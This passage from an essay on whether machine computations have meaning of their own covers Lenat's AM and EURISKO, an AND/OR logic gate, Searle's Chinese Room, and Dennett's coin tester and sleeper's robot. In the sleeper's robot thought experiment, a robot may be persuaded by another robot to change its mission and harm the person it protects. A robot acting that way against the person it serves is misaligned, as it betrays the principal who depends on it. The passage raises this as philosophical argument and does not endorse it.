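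Lenat credited himself with 60 percent of the winning solution and EURISKO with 40 percent. The discussion of *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* suggests that even this may overstate EURISKO's share, since Lenat had an interest in promoting the program, and that EURISKO probably did mostly calculations too tedious to do by hand. Nobody can check the percentages without a record of who proposed what. On either estimate, the win is poor evidence that EURISKO could find such a fleet alone, but better evidence that a person who knew little about the game, working with a program, could beat people who knew it well.

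### The recovered code

For decades outsiders could not examine either program, and Lenat told people who asked that he had kept no copies. In November 2023, a few months after his death, a programmer searched for file names printed in the thesis and found the files in an archive of Stanford's old AI laboratory. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that a password had protected them during Lenat's lifetime. The code is dense and often uncommented. Another enthusiast has since run EURISKO "with almost no changes" on a revived version of its original Lisp system.

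The programs were real, and at least one still works, but White_Flame does not report that anyone has reproduced the primes or the winning fleets. According to white-flame's *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, the surviving AM files date from about 1977, so they may differ from the version in the thesis. Lenat's later work on EURISKO at Xerox is probably lost. With the code, researchers can do what Ritchie and Hanna's readers could not, which is to take out one rule at a time, leave the concepts unnamed, and see which discoveries the program still makes.

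### Where a hard-coded system stops

AM could reach concepts that Lenat had never thought of, but its representation was one limit on what it could find. Every concept had to fit the same two dozen or so facets, and AM could not add another. In a passage reprinted in *Doug Lenat* (2023), Lenat and Brown say their experience with both programs had shown that finding a suitable representation was as serious a bottleneck as getting knowledge from people into the machine. EURISKO loosened this limit by inventing slots, but only after Lenat had designed a language in which small changes to a heuristic made sense.

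AM's standards of interest were also fixed, although it could change the ratings of individual concepts. Its rules favoured coincidence, symmetry and links to concepts that already had high ratings. AM once kept combining the empty set with other concepts and rated the results as exciting because each combination equalled the empty set. It also kept composing the operation Compose with itself. Lenat saw that this was silly and added a rule to discourage repetition. AM could not have made that judgement itself, even with more computing time.

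AM got new facts by testing its conjectures on examples, which often refuted them. But it could not learn from a failed conjecture that its standard for an interesting conjecture was poor. Lenat had once tried to give it ideas from outside mathematics by adding small simulations of physical situations. He took them out because AM could derive from them only the relationships he had foreseen.

The fleet game gave EURISKO an independent test of its ideas, which AM had lacked. A fleet won or lost regardless of how the program's rules or its author rated it, so a design that looked absurd could still win. Genetic programming also relies on this kind of test, but does without most of the hand-written rules.

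## A logic gate that computes AND or OR: do people give a computation its meaning?

According to the operator-meaning argument, AM's collections of Ts were about numbers only because people read them that way. A single logic gate is the smallest device we can use to examine this claim.

### One device, two functions

A logic gate is a circuit whose output voltage depends on its input voltages. Computer chips consist largely of such gates. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) describe a gate with two inputs, an example they take from an earlier paper by Spencer and colleagues. Its output is 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise.

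| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 volts means 1 | If 0 volts means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The same device can compute AND or OR, depending on which voltage means 1. If 5 volts means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is AND. If 0 volts means 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, which is OR.

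This supports premise M2, that physical form does not settle what a symbol stands for, but it does limit what the gate can be read as computing. If a reader can choose the labels separately for each of the three wires, the gate has eight possible readings, including AND, OR and their opposites. In all of them, one combination of inputs produces a different output from the other three. No choice of labels turns the gate into "exactly one input is 1", because that function gives one output for two of the combinations and the opposite output for the other two. The device therefore rules out half of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, however the voltages are labelled.

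Bishop and Nasuto grant that the number of consistent readings falls as a system gets more complex, but they maintain that what it computes still depends on which voltage counts as true. For some circuits, even that choice makes no difference. One kind of circuit that computers use for addition has three inputs and two outputs, and the outputs give the number of high inputs in binary. If two inputs are high, the outputs are high and low. If high counts as 1, they read 10, which is binary for 2. With the labels swapped, one input is a 1 and the outputs read 01, which is binary for 1. The circuit counts the 1s correctly on both readings.

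### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980) gives the best-known version of the argument that people give a computation its meaning. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, he assumes that the machine has symbols and questions whether anything in it understands them. He was responding to claims about a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although the story didn't say. Enthusiasts took such answers as evidence that the program understood the story.

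Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. He follows a set of rules in English for which shapes to hand out in response to which others. Unknown to him, the people outside call some of the papers a story, others questions, and the ones he returns answers. In time the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that his answers match a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program, Searle concluded that the computer doesn't understand either. He wrote that the intentionality computers appear to have really belongs to their programmers and users.

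Searle considered the brain a machine and thought a man-made machine could think if it duplicated the causal powers by which brains produce thought. His argument is therefore independent of the origin argument. It applies equally to a program that evolved without a designer, since the man in the Chinese room could also follow that program's rules without understanding the symbols.

According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. This answer assumes that a person must understand whatever a process in his head understands. Searle considered a version of this objection in which the man has one subsystem for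 English and another for Chinese. He replied that the Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", but whether it knows only that is the point in dispute.

Searle also found it absurd that a man plus some bits of paper could understand what the man alone does not. A letter in The New York Review of Books quotes him as writing that the paper adds nothing to the powers of the man's brain, and replies that nobody had claimed it did. The letter also points out that the imagined program would be many orders of magnitude grander than any then in existence. "Bits of paper" suggests a few pages of notes, and intuitions about a few pages are a poor guide to a program on that scale. The thought experiment shows that a person can carry out a program without understanding what it is about, but it leaves open whether something else in the room understands.

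The robot reply challenges premise M3, that only people can supply an interpretation. If the program controlled a robot with a camera and limbs, its symbols would be causally connected to actual hamburgers, whether or not anyone read the symbols. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and others move the legs, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes. He added that anyone who makes this reply concedes that thinking involves more than manipulating symbols. That is a problem for someone who believes the program alone is enough, but not for someone who only wants to show that a machine's symbols could be about something without an operator. His ignorance of the camera matters only if he is the one who has to understand, which defenders of the systems reply deny.

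### A wall that runs a word processor

A decade later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle decided that he had conceded too much. In his Chinese room argument, he had assumed there was a fact about which program was running. He now argued that the physics contains no such fact, because treating something as a computer requires assigning 0s and 1s to its states, and being a 1 is not a physical feature like mass. He cited the philosopher Ned Block's description of gates that work at 4 and 7 volts, in which Block said that a voltage counts as 1 only by convention. The AND/OR gate is a stronger example, because changing the convention also changes which function it computes.

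Searle compared computers with chairs. We might find a chair-shaped object in nature, but it would function as a chair only for someone who used it as one. He also argued that on the textbook definition, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same form as the program.

Hilary Putnam made a more general argument in 1988. As Bishop and Nasuto recount it, any physical system can count as carrying out any computation for a limited time, if its states are suitably mapped to the program's. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B, and a stone warming in the sun passes through four slightly different physical states. If the stone's first and third states stand for A and its second and fourth for B, the stone has gone through the program's states in the right order. Putnam had done much to establish the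 theory that minds are computational, and this argument was part of his case for abandoning it.

David Chalmers answered that going through the right states is not enough. According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026), his reply also requires that the system would have behaved correctly in cases that did not occur. If both inputs to the gate stay at 5 volts all day, its output stays at 5 volts too, and a wire fixed at 5 volts would leave the same record. But if one input had dropped to 0, only the gate's output would have dropped. The mapping for the stone likewise gives no reason to think that the stone would have gone into the right states if the program had received different input.

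This is a good answer to Putnam, but it doesn't resolve the original example of the gate. The gate's truth table covers every combination of inputs, including those that never occur, and it fits both AND and OR. Searle had already allowed that a stricter definition of computation, which took account of causal relations between states, could probably rule out the claim that the wall runs WordStar. His deeper objection was that even a proper computer is a computer only relative to someone who interprets it.

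Searle held that brains, like machines, compute only relative to an observer, yet think because of what their neurons do. So a thing can think even though every description of it as a computer depends on an observer. A chip also has physical processes that go on however anyone describes them. If Searle is right, we can't infer that a chip thinks from the program it runs, but we also can't conclude that it doesn't think just because "running a program" is somebody's description of it.

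### Does a calculator do arithmetic?

Searle describes a computer that multiplies six by eight by repeated addition. It adds by converting the numbers to binary, and at the lowest level it only writes and erases 0s and 1s. Defenders of the computational theory of mind, he says, readily admit that the multiplication depends on an observer's interpretation, but want to say that the 0s and 1s are really there. He thinks that if they admit this about the multiplication, they must also admit it about the 0s and 1s.

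Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, had already concluded that computers do not even do arithmetic. He distinguished what an agent does with an instrument from what the instrument itself does. We might say that a key opened a door, but a person opened it by turning the key. In the same way, a person adds with a calculator, and the calculator only manipulates electrical impulses to which people have given numerical meanings. He also argued that symbols carry information for something only if they are relevant to it, and that numbers are not relevant to a calculator.

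The distinction between agents and instruments works well for a calculator, which does nothing until someone presses its keys. It is less convincing for a program that selects its own next task, as AM did, because the user does less with it. Dretske's demand for relevance applies just as strongly to such a program, since one can still ask whether anything it does unattended matters to the program.

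### The mapmaker

Lerchner (2026) revives the argument from observer-relativity in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, arguing that nothing a program computes could make it conscious. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but does not speak for the company, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). His paper appeared in March. Later that year, Ma and Kanai replied to arguments of this kind, and Bishop and Nasuto defended them. All three papers are about consciousness, not intelligence.

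Lerchner starts from the standard account of what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation. The system goes from state p to state p′, the abstract computation goes from A to A′, and a mapping f connects the two, with f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′. In the gate, p might be two inputs at 5 volts and p′ an output at 5 volts. Under one mapping, A is "1 and 1" and A′ is "1", while under another, A is "0 and 0" and A′ is "0". Lerchner asks where A and f come from.

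He answers that both come from a "mapmaker", a living agent with experiences. He accepts that a transistor may settle near 5 volts by itself, as a physical fact, but he argues that only a mapmaker treats 4.9 and 5.1 volts as the same symbol from a fixed alphabet. In his example, a device steps through a series of voltages that could represent a melody, the same melody played backwards or a run of stock prices, and nothing in the voltages favours one of these readings. He thinks the concepts in the alphabet also come from experience, so that a concept of red requires having seen red. He concludes that computation presupposes consciousness, and that explaining consciousness by computation would therefore be circular.

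The weakest step is the one from concepts to experience. *Computation Enables Action*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, reports Alex Bogdan's objection that Lerchner assumes having a concept requires consciousness, which "risks deciding the issue by definition". A program can sort red things from others, use the sorting to decide what to do next, and correct its mistakes. Lerchner calls the result statistical compression, not a concept. He may define "concept" that way, but then his definition already contains most of his conclusion.

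*Computation Enables Action* also objects that processing symbols changes the world, as when a robot closes its gripper or a language model holds a conversation. Lerchner would accept the example but say that the voltage closed the gripper and the meaning of the symbols had no effect. He argues that the machine would do the same if its symbols referred to nothing. But a neuron also fires because of its electrical state, and we could describe a whole arm movement in terms of electricity and chemistry without mentioning what the person wanted. Lerchner replies that in a living thing the meaning is itself a physical state, made of experience. The examples of the gate and the melody provide no evidence for this theory about brains.

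He also concedes a point relevant to the robot reply, that a robot with sensors does solve the part of the problem that concerns reference, because its internal symbols match up with things outside it. He denies only that the robot thereby experiences anything. Someone interested only in whether a machine's symbols can be about hamburgers, not whether the machine can taste them, could accept this and reject M3.

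### Labels, variables and structure

Ma and Kanai think that arguments like Lerchner's conflate different things people do when they describe a system. People label its states, for example as "1", "red" or "Beethoven's Fifth". They also choose variables, which means deciding where the system ends, what to measure and which disturbances to consider. But once they have made those choices, the system's own dynamics determine how each part would respond to a change in another. A choice of variables, unlike a label, can be empirically wrong, because it leads to predictions that an experiment may refute.

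For the gate, the labels are the 0s and 1s. Swapping them doesn't affect whether a change in the output voltage switches the next transistor. The gate's structure also stays the same under every relabelling: one combination of inputs gives a different output from the other three. Someone who tracked the colour of the casing instead of the voltages would find no pattern, because colour is a bad choice of variable.

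Ma and Kanai mention a way to measure such structure, called effective information. Roughly, one sets a system's state at random and asks how much this tells us about what it does next. If the gate's four input combinations are equally likely, the output is high a quarter of the time, so the measure comes to

−¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ ≈ 0.81 bits.

Under the OR reading, the output is 1 three quarters of the time instead of one quarter. This swaps the two terms but leaves the total unchanged, because the total depends on the device and not on the labels. A gate that tests whether exactly one input is high scores a full bit.

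The choice of variables is harder to defend. Imagine a device whose output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and halfway between when they differ. It computes AND if we group the middle voltage with the low one, and OR if we group it with the high one, without any labels being swapped. The device by itself does not favour either grouping. But if its output feeds a transistor that switches on only at the high voltage, the rest of the machine treats middle and low alike, so AND is the better description. Ma and Kanai make a similar point about digits, which a machine groups by how it processes them. They admit that they have no principle by which a system picks out its own boundary and variables, and they rely on experiments to show that some choices are better than others.

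That seems right, and any science works this way. The heart is a pump and also a gland, depending on what one is studying, but nobody infers that cardiologists create its structure. Ma and Kanai show that a machine can have a computational structure without an interpreter, but they don't show that the structure is about anything, which a critic of the operator-meaning argument also needs. A structure in which one combination of inputs differs from the other three could represent a safety lock that needs two keys, a vote that has to be unanimous, or nothing at all.

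### Metabolism and something at stake

Bishop and Nasuto attribute this view to Kanai and raise two objections to it. They accept that voltages act on voltages whether or not anyone is watching. Their first objection is that "the right causal structure" describes a type of system, and types are abstract, so someone still has to decide which systems belong to the type. This argument proves too much, because "living cell" and "metabolism" are types as well. If an observer must decide what falls under them, then Bishop and Nasuto's own account of consciousness also depends on an observer.

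Bishop and Nasuto's second objection is that two systems with the same causal structure could still differ physically in a way that matters. On their account, consciousness requires a metabolism. A living cell constantly rebuilds the parts that keep it going, whereas an engineer makes and assembles the parts of a robot. Hunger therefore matters to an animal, because the animal will die if it doesn't eat, but nothing that happens to an ordinary robot matters to the robot. They allow that an artificial system could meet this condition, but only if it really maintained itself and didn't just simulate doing so.

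Nasuto and colleagues once built a mobile robot controlled by living rat neurons grown on a grid of electrodes, and it showed no sign of understanding. Bishop and Nasuto infer that living tissue is not enough without a whole organism. But almost any theory would lead us to expect no understanding from a dish of neurons steering a robot. Bishop and Nasuto also cite work by the biologist Robert Rosen and his student Aloisius Louie on systems in which the whole produces and repairs all the parts. Louie proved that a system either has this property completely or lacks it, so adding components can't bring a system gradually closer to it. Even so, a theorem about self-production can't establish that self-production gives a state its meaning.

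The most useful part of their account comes from the philosopher Mark Bickhard. A symbol in a computer seems to be right or wrong only by someone's standard. Bickhard suggests that an organism has its own standard, because whether a representation is correct depends on whether acting on it helps the organism survive. A bacterium that swims towards a poison as if it were food has made a mistake, whether or not anyone judges it to be one. This idea meets Dretske's demand that symbols be relevant to the thing that uses them, and explains how M3 could be false for living things and true for computers.

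The need to stay alive works badly as a condition for intelligence. Whether a number is prime doesn't depend on whether believing it helps anyone survive, and a proof can be correct even if the mathematician starves while finishing it. If people can have thoughts whose correctness doesn't depend on their own survival, then staying alive is at most where meaning began, and we still need to explain how thoughts came to be about primes. Bishop and Nasuto could say that only something with a metabolism can come to have such thoughts, but they argue this for consciousness, not for mathematical skill.

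### Proofs and games

Lerchner's view of consciousness is compatible with machines becoming extremely capable. Lerchner expects them to, and calls such a machine a "non-sentient tool". How much of this debate applies to intelligence depends on whether winning a game or getting a proof right is also relative to the labels someone assigns.

Bishop and Nasuto describe a chess program that plays against a person and then, in an art installation, controls a strip of coloured lights, with the colour of each lamp corresponding to a piece. They conclude that there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from how people use it. People do decide whether the program is playing chess, but they don't decide how well it plays.

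A simpler game makes this clear. Two players take turns choosing different numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit into a square:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

The sets of three that add up to 15 are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals. The number game is therefore noughts and crosses with different labels, so a program that never loses at one never loses at the other. Relabelling changes which game the program is playing, but not how well it plays.

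People do have to say which outcome counts as winning. Samuel's checkers program would have learned to lose if he had reversed one sign, and an excellent player of ordinary checkers is terrible at the version in which the aim is to lose. But the same is true of human players. Walter Hellman was world champion only because people had agreed on the rules of checkers, but nobody thinks his skill was in the spectators' minds.

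Putnam's stone is not a counterexample to this conclusion. After a game of chess, someone could write a mapping under which the stone's states spelled out a winning series of moves, but they would have to know those moves already, so all the chess would be in the mapping. With a real chess program, a weak player can write down what each output means before the game starts, and the program will still beat strong opponents. The test is whether someone without the skill can fix a key in advance and use it to read off good answers to new problems, which is possible with programs but not with stones or walls.

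Proofs are similar. Each line of a formal proof is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and a consistent change of symbols doesn't affect this. For example, a machine may infer "p" from "p and q". The relabelling that turns AND into OR also swaps true and false, so we have to read each line as a denial. The machine has then inferred that p is false because "p or q" is false, which is valid. It seems to make the invalid inference from "p or q" to "p" only if we read AND as OR without also swapping true and false. Labels determine what the machine has proved, but they can't make a valid argument invalid if the reader applies them consistently.

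Premise M4, that a system whose states have only borrowed meaning is not intelligent in its own right, therefore fails if intelligence is skill at solving problems. It may still hold if intelligence requires states that mean something to the system. A proof is about primes because mathematicians gave the word "prime" its meaning, and the proof's validity doesn't make it about primes for the machine that found it. A machine's states would have a meaning of their own only if something other than a reader tied them to the world. A camera, a metabolism or a history of selection might do that.

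## A coin-testing machine moved to Panama: can selection give a state its own meaning?

If a history of selection can give a state its meaning, then an evolved program might have meanings that nobody gave it. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) argued that all meaning, including the meaning of human thoughts, comes from selection. He began with the coin tester in a soft-drink machine.

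### From quarters to balboas

The machine comes from an American factory and accepts US quarters. When a quarter goes in, the coin tester enters a physical state that Dennett calls Q, which we can read as "here is a US quarter". The tester sometimes rejects good quarters and accepts slugs, which are worthless discs of about the right size and weight. These are errors because the tester is a quarter detector, which it is only because its builders, owners and users want quarters. Going by its physics alone, we could also describe it as a device that detects quarters and slugs alike, and then accepting a slug would be correct.

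Someone then ships the machine to Panama to accept quarter-balboas. A coin dealer had told Dennett that standard vending machines can't distinguish US quarters from the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984, which American mints struck from the same stock. The same coins still put the tester in the same state, but the state now means "here is a quarter-balboa". It is now correct to accept a quarter-balboa and an error to accept a US quarter, the reverse of before, while accepting a slug is still an error.

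Dennett, like the philosopher Ruth Millikan, thinks that when the meaning changes depends on why the machine is there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to detect balboas, then the first balboa it accepts is a correct identification. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, and the new meaning begins when someone notices that the machine is useful and starts using it to detect balboas.

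So far, the example supports premise M3, that only people supply meaning. Unlike with the AND/OR gate, nobody has to relabel anything, but people still assign the machine its job. Dennett (1993) explained in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, a later reply to critics, that he had chosen a very simple device so that nobody would argue about it. Anyone who thinks human thoughts work differently must then explain the difference.

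### The sleeper's robot

Complicated things can also have derived intentionality. An encyclopedia is about thousands of subjects, but only because people wrote it for other people to read. If we put its contents into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user might think someone was answering, but the system would still be a tool. Dennett finds this line of thought persuasive but says it is not really an argument. To see where it leads, he imagines a much more capable artifact.

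A person wants to see the 25th century and can do so only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for four centuries, and the sleeper can't count on distant descendants to provide them. A fixed installation couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway through it, so the sleeper puts the capsule inside a giant robot. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. Other people's robots may compete with it for supplies, so it has to work out when to cooperate. It might take up projects that harm the sleeper, for instance if another robot persuades it to change its mission.

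Suppose we insist that the robot's states still have only derived intentionality. Dennett draws the following conclusion:

- R1. The robot's states have only derived intentionality, because engineers built it to serve someone else's ends.
- R2. Natural selection built human beings in much the same way, as "survival machines" for their genes.
- Conclusion: human thoughts have only derived intentionality too.

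The phrase in R2 comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins. Genes can't gather information or act quickly, but they last longer in bodies that can. People may ignore their genes' interests and adopt other goals, just as the robot may abandon the sleeper.

This is a problem for premise M4. If borrowed meaning prevents the robot from being intelligent in its own right, then by this reasoning people aren't intelligent in their own right either.

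The obvious reply is that the engineers had a purpose in mind and natural selection did not. Dennett agrees that genes "could not be more stupid" and that natural selection represents nothing. It favoured hearts because they circulate blood, not because they thump, but without any idea of blood or hearts. He says human meaning derives from this process. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* defines original intentionality as intentionality that does not derive from other intentionality. By that definition, meaning that comes from a process without thoughts is original. Dennett could accept this, since he says natural selection deserves to be called the original source. But the definition separates the robot from the sleeper, because only the robot's meanings come from somebody's thoughts.

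Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, argues against R2 on biological grounds. A programmer's design is enough to explain what a program is for, but Nanay thinks natural selection is not enough to explain what a mind is for. One reason is the philosopher Elliott Sober's disputed argument that selection only eliminates. If a child inherits a useful mutation from its mother, the mutation and inheritance explain why the child has the trait, and the death of an uncle who lacked it does not.

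Nanay also argues that a person's heart is for pumping only if it is the same type of part as the ancestral hearts that selection favoured, and that it is hard to say what makes it the same type. It can't be shape, because a malformed heart is still a heart, or function, because that is what we are trying to explain. Common descent alone would be too broad a test, because it would make an eagle's wing the same type of part as an ancient amphibian's foreleg.

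The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reasonable answer from Karen Neander and Alex Rosenberg. They would trace the line of descent and divide it wherever selection for a given effect started or stopped, which doesn't require knowing the function in advance. This would be easier for evolved programs than for hearts, since a computer can record every ancestor.

### Is there a deeper fact?

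When Dennett first raised the coin tester in a discussion, the philosopher Jerry Fodor called it irrelevant, agreeing with Searle that such artifacts have only derived intentionality. Fodor and Searle think people are different. Suppose Jones lands on a planet where animals called schmorses look just like horses. He sees one and has the thought he usually has when he sees a horse. He may be wrongly thinking it is a horse or, for the first time, rightly thinking it is a schmorse. Fodor and Searle hold that there is a fact about which of these he is thinking, even if nobody can discover it.

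Dennett denies this. He thinks that if two interpretations fit a thing's job and history equally well, nothing further makes one of them right, for Jones as much as for the coin tester. In *Can Natural Teleology Ground Logic?*, Choi (2025) replies that such hard cases may show only that a concept has vague boundaries. For example, many objects between a chair and a pile of sawdust are not clearly chairs, but "chair" still has a definite meaning.

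Those who believe in a deeper fact need to say what it is. Searle appeals to the causal powers of the brain. Fodor proposed that "horse" means horse because mistaken uses of the word depend on its connection with horses, and that connection doesn't depend on the mistakes. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse says "horse" only because the word is already connected with horses. Dennett objects that this doesn't show that "horse" means horse rather than "horse or anything that looks like one". *Deconstructing Dennett Darwin* (Fodor, 1996), a later attack on Dennett's evolutionary theory, argues that the intentionality of minds is quite different from anything the theory provides.

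In a letter to Dennett, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1986) doubted that the coin tester was typical. He argued that such ambiguity is rare and arises only when a problem has some symmetry. Most cases are more like a coded message. A short one may have two sensible solutions, but a long one almost never does, and he expected any reasonably elaborate robot to allow only one interpretation too. He is probably right, which would leave little room for dispute about what a complex machine's states mean. But a coded message has one solution because somebody wrote it, so having only one interpretation doesn't show that a machine's states got their meaning without people.

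### What a part is for

Millikan agrees with Dennett that selection is important but thinks it fixes meaning more firmly than he allows. She relies on the idea of a proper function, which is what a part is for. Roughly, it is whatever earlier parts of the same type did that caused selection to favour them. Hearts pump and thump, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only pumping is a heart's function. A heart that can't pump still has this function, which is why we can call it defective. Whether a part succeeds or fails then depends on its history, not on what anyone wants.

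Millikan gets from functions to meanings by considering how a signal has helped the creatures that use it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors only when danger was near, so the splash means danger. A splash without danger is a false alarm even if no observer interprets it as one.

The frog is a harder case. It snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies, but it will also swallow a lead pellet. On Millikan's account, the signal from the frog's eye means food, because snapping helped its ancestors only when there was food to catch. The signal is therefore wrong about the pellet. Neander thinks it means "something small, dark and moving", because the frog's visual system can't detect nutrition and so selection can't have favoured it for doing so. On her account, the signal is right about the pellet and would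 be wrong if, say, something large and looming triggered it. Fodor argued that selection can't determine which reading is correct if the flies and the small, dark, moving things were always the same things where frogs evolved.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual reply to Fodor is that selection favours a part for what it causes, not for what merely accompanies it. This explains why hearts are not for thumping, but it doesn't settle the frog's case. Frogs ate by responding to small, dark, moving things, so both the response and the food helped cause the selection.

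Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, accepts that there may be no principled way to choose between a fly, food and a particular protein as the meaning of the frog's signal. But she argues that such vagueness is local and doesn't make all meaning uncertain. That seems right, because nothing in the history of frogs would allow the signal to mean that rain is coming. The remaining vagueness also gives little support to M3, because an interpreter who chose between "food" and "small, dark thing" would be choosing within limits already set by the frog's ancestry.

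It is less clear how many of our concepts this kind of theory can explain. Quarks are everywhere, so our ancestors can't have gained an advantage by detecting where they were, yet people think about quarks. Defenders reply that people build complex concepts out of simple ones, or that learning is itself a kind of selection. Nobody has yet shown in detail how either process produces our most sophisticated concepts.

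### Dretske on learning

Fred Dretske, who had denied that calculators do arithmetic, wanted a kind of meaning that people do not assign. He started with what he called natural meaning. The ring of a working doorbell naturally means that someone is pressing the button. Natural meaning doesn't depend on people, but unlike a belief, it can't be wrong, because a ring set off by a short circuit doesn't have that meaning at all.

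Dretske looked for natural errors in certain marine bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that guide them down into low-oxygen mud, where they thrive. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. We could say that the magnets have misrepresented where the safe mud is, or that they have correctly indicated the local magnetic field. Dretske thought that nothing determined which description was right, because the bacteria had only one way of finding the mud.

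He thought that learning made the difference. An animal that can keep learning new signs of the same thing has no fixed list of signs, so its inner state must represent the thing itself. He wrote to Dennett that an artifact could acquire original intentionality but could not be created with it. The sleeper's robot might acquire meanings of its own after learning from its surroundings for some time, but its engineers could not give it those meanings by correctly predicting what it would encounter.

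Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between learning and use. During learning, whatever triggers a state helps to give it its meaning, so nothing can count as an error until learning ends. Fodor asked whether anything marks that end. Programs often do have a clear break between learning and use. Samuel's Beta player, for example, kept its weights fixed for a whole game. But the designer decides when learning stops, and it is hard to see why stopping it would give a state a definite meaning that it lacked before.

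The theory also seemed to leave inborn states without meaning. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, rolls other eggs out of the nest without having learned that they contain rivals. Dretske accepted this consequence at first, but he later required learning only for the kind of meaning that explains behaviour. Dennett argues that if trial and error during one life can give a state a meaning, trial and error over the history of a species can do the same. His argument seems right unless something besides trial and error makes learning special.

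### Swampman

If meaning depends on history, something with the right structure and the wrong history has no thoughts. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 2014) quotes a story that the philosopher Donald Davidson used to illustrate this in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This "Swampman" moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles. Davidson denied that the replica could recognize his friends or mean anything by its words, because it had never met them or learned to speak.

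Millikan had imagined a similar double in 1984. She cared mainly about its missing evolutionary history, whereas Davidson cared about its missing personal history. She argues that nothing in Swampman works either properly or improperly, because none of his organs is *for* anything. If cannibals could make good soup from his brain, making soup would be as much its function as thinking. She also argues that his present abilities don't determine whom or what he is thinking about. Swampman would respond in the same way to Davidson's wife and to a perfect lookalike from Australia, and nothing about him makes one response correct and the other a mistake.

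Many people find it absurd to say that Swampman has no thoughts. Dretske tried to weaken this intuition by imagining that a storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a replica of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed the gauge to measure anything, so we have no grounds for calling it broken, though we might want to. The argument is convincing for the gauge, but someone could accept that Swampman's organs have no functions and still believe that he has thoughts.

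Swampman also shows that these theories completely separate meaning from skill, since he could prove any theorem that Davidson could. Similarly, a search might breed a program while a person happened to type exactly the same code. The bred program's states might then have meanings of their own and the typed program's states only borrowed ones, although no test of behaviour could distinguish the two programs. Anyone who thinks that intelligence requires states with their own meanings would have to accept that two programs could always do the same thing and yet only one be intelligent.

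### Does it matter what does the selecting?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, selection can give a state original meaning only if the process doesn't depend on anyone's thoughts or purposes. Besides natural selection, some philosophers count learning by reward, or the spread of ideas through a culture.

If a person examines candidate programs and keeps the ones she likes, the states of those programs have borrowed meaning, like those of the coin tester that the Pepsi franchise chose. But it would be strange to apply this rule strictly to animals and say that a sheepdog's awareness of a stray sheep has only borrowed meaning because a farmer chose its parents for their herding.

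If programs copy themselves and simply survive or disappear, nobody's preferences decide which ones remain. This selection meets the condition for the same reason the selection of frogs does, even though someone built the computer.

A fitness function falls between these cases. It compares numbers without thought, but a person wrote it for a purpose. Suppose an engineer breeds coin testers and gives them a point for each quarter accepted and each slug refused. All the slugs in her tests happen to be light, so the winning testers just weigh the coin. Later, one of them accepts a heavy slug. As with the frog and the pellet, Millikan's and Neander's methods give different results. Accepting the slug is an error by Millikan's method, because accepting a coin had earned points only when the coin was a quarter, but it is correct by Neander's, because selection had favoured a response to weight.

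Neither method depends on what the engineer intended. If some balboas had got into her box of quarters by mistake, the testers would have earned points for accepting them too, and by Millikan's method accepting a balboa would then be correct. So an evolved state's function can differ from what its designer intended. A critic can still say that the state's meaning is borrowed indirectly from the engineer, since the scoring rule exists only because she had a purpose.

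Philosophers also disagree about whether selection by an agent with purposes differs in kind from selection without one. In a 2008 remark quoted by HuffPost, Fodor questioned whether artificial selection could be a model for natural selection, because nature has no designer. Dennett sees only a difference of degree, since some engineers adopt whatever solution happens to occur to them while others have brilliant insights.

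| Account | What gives a state its meaning | Do designed and evolved programs differ in kind? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | The causal powers of a brain, or equivalent powers | No, because running a program is never enough |
| Fodor | The way a thought depends on what it is about | No, because selection plays no part |
| Dennett | The state's job, on the best interpretation | No, only in degree |
| Dretske | Learning | No, but programs that learn differ from those that don't |
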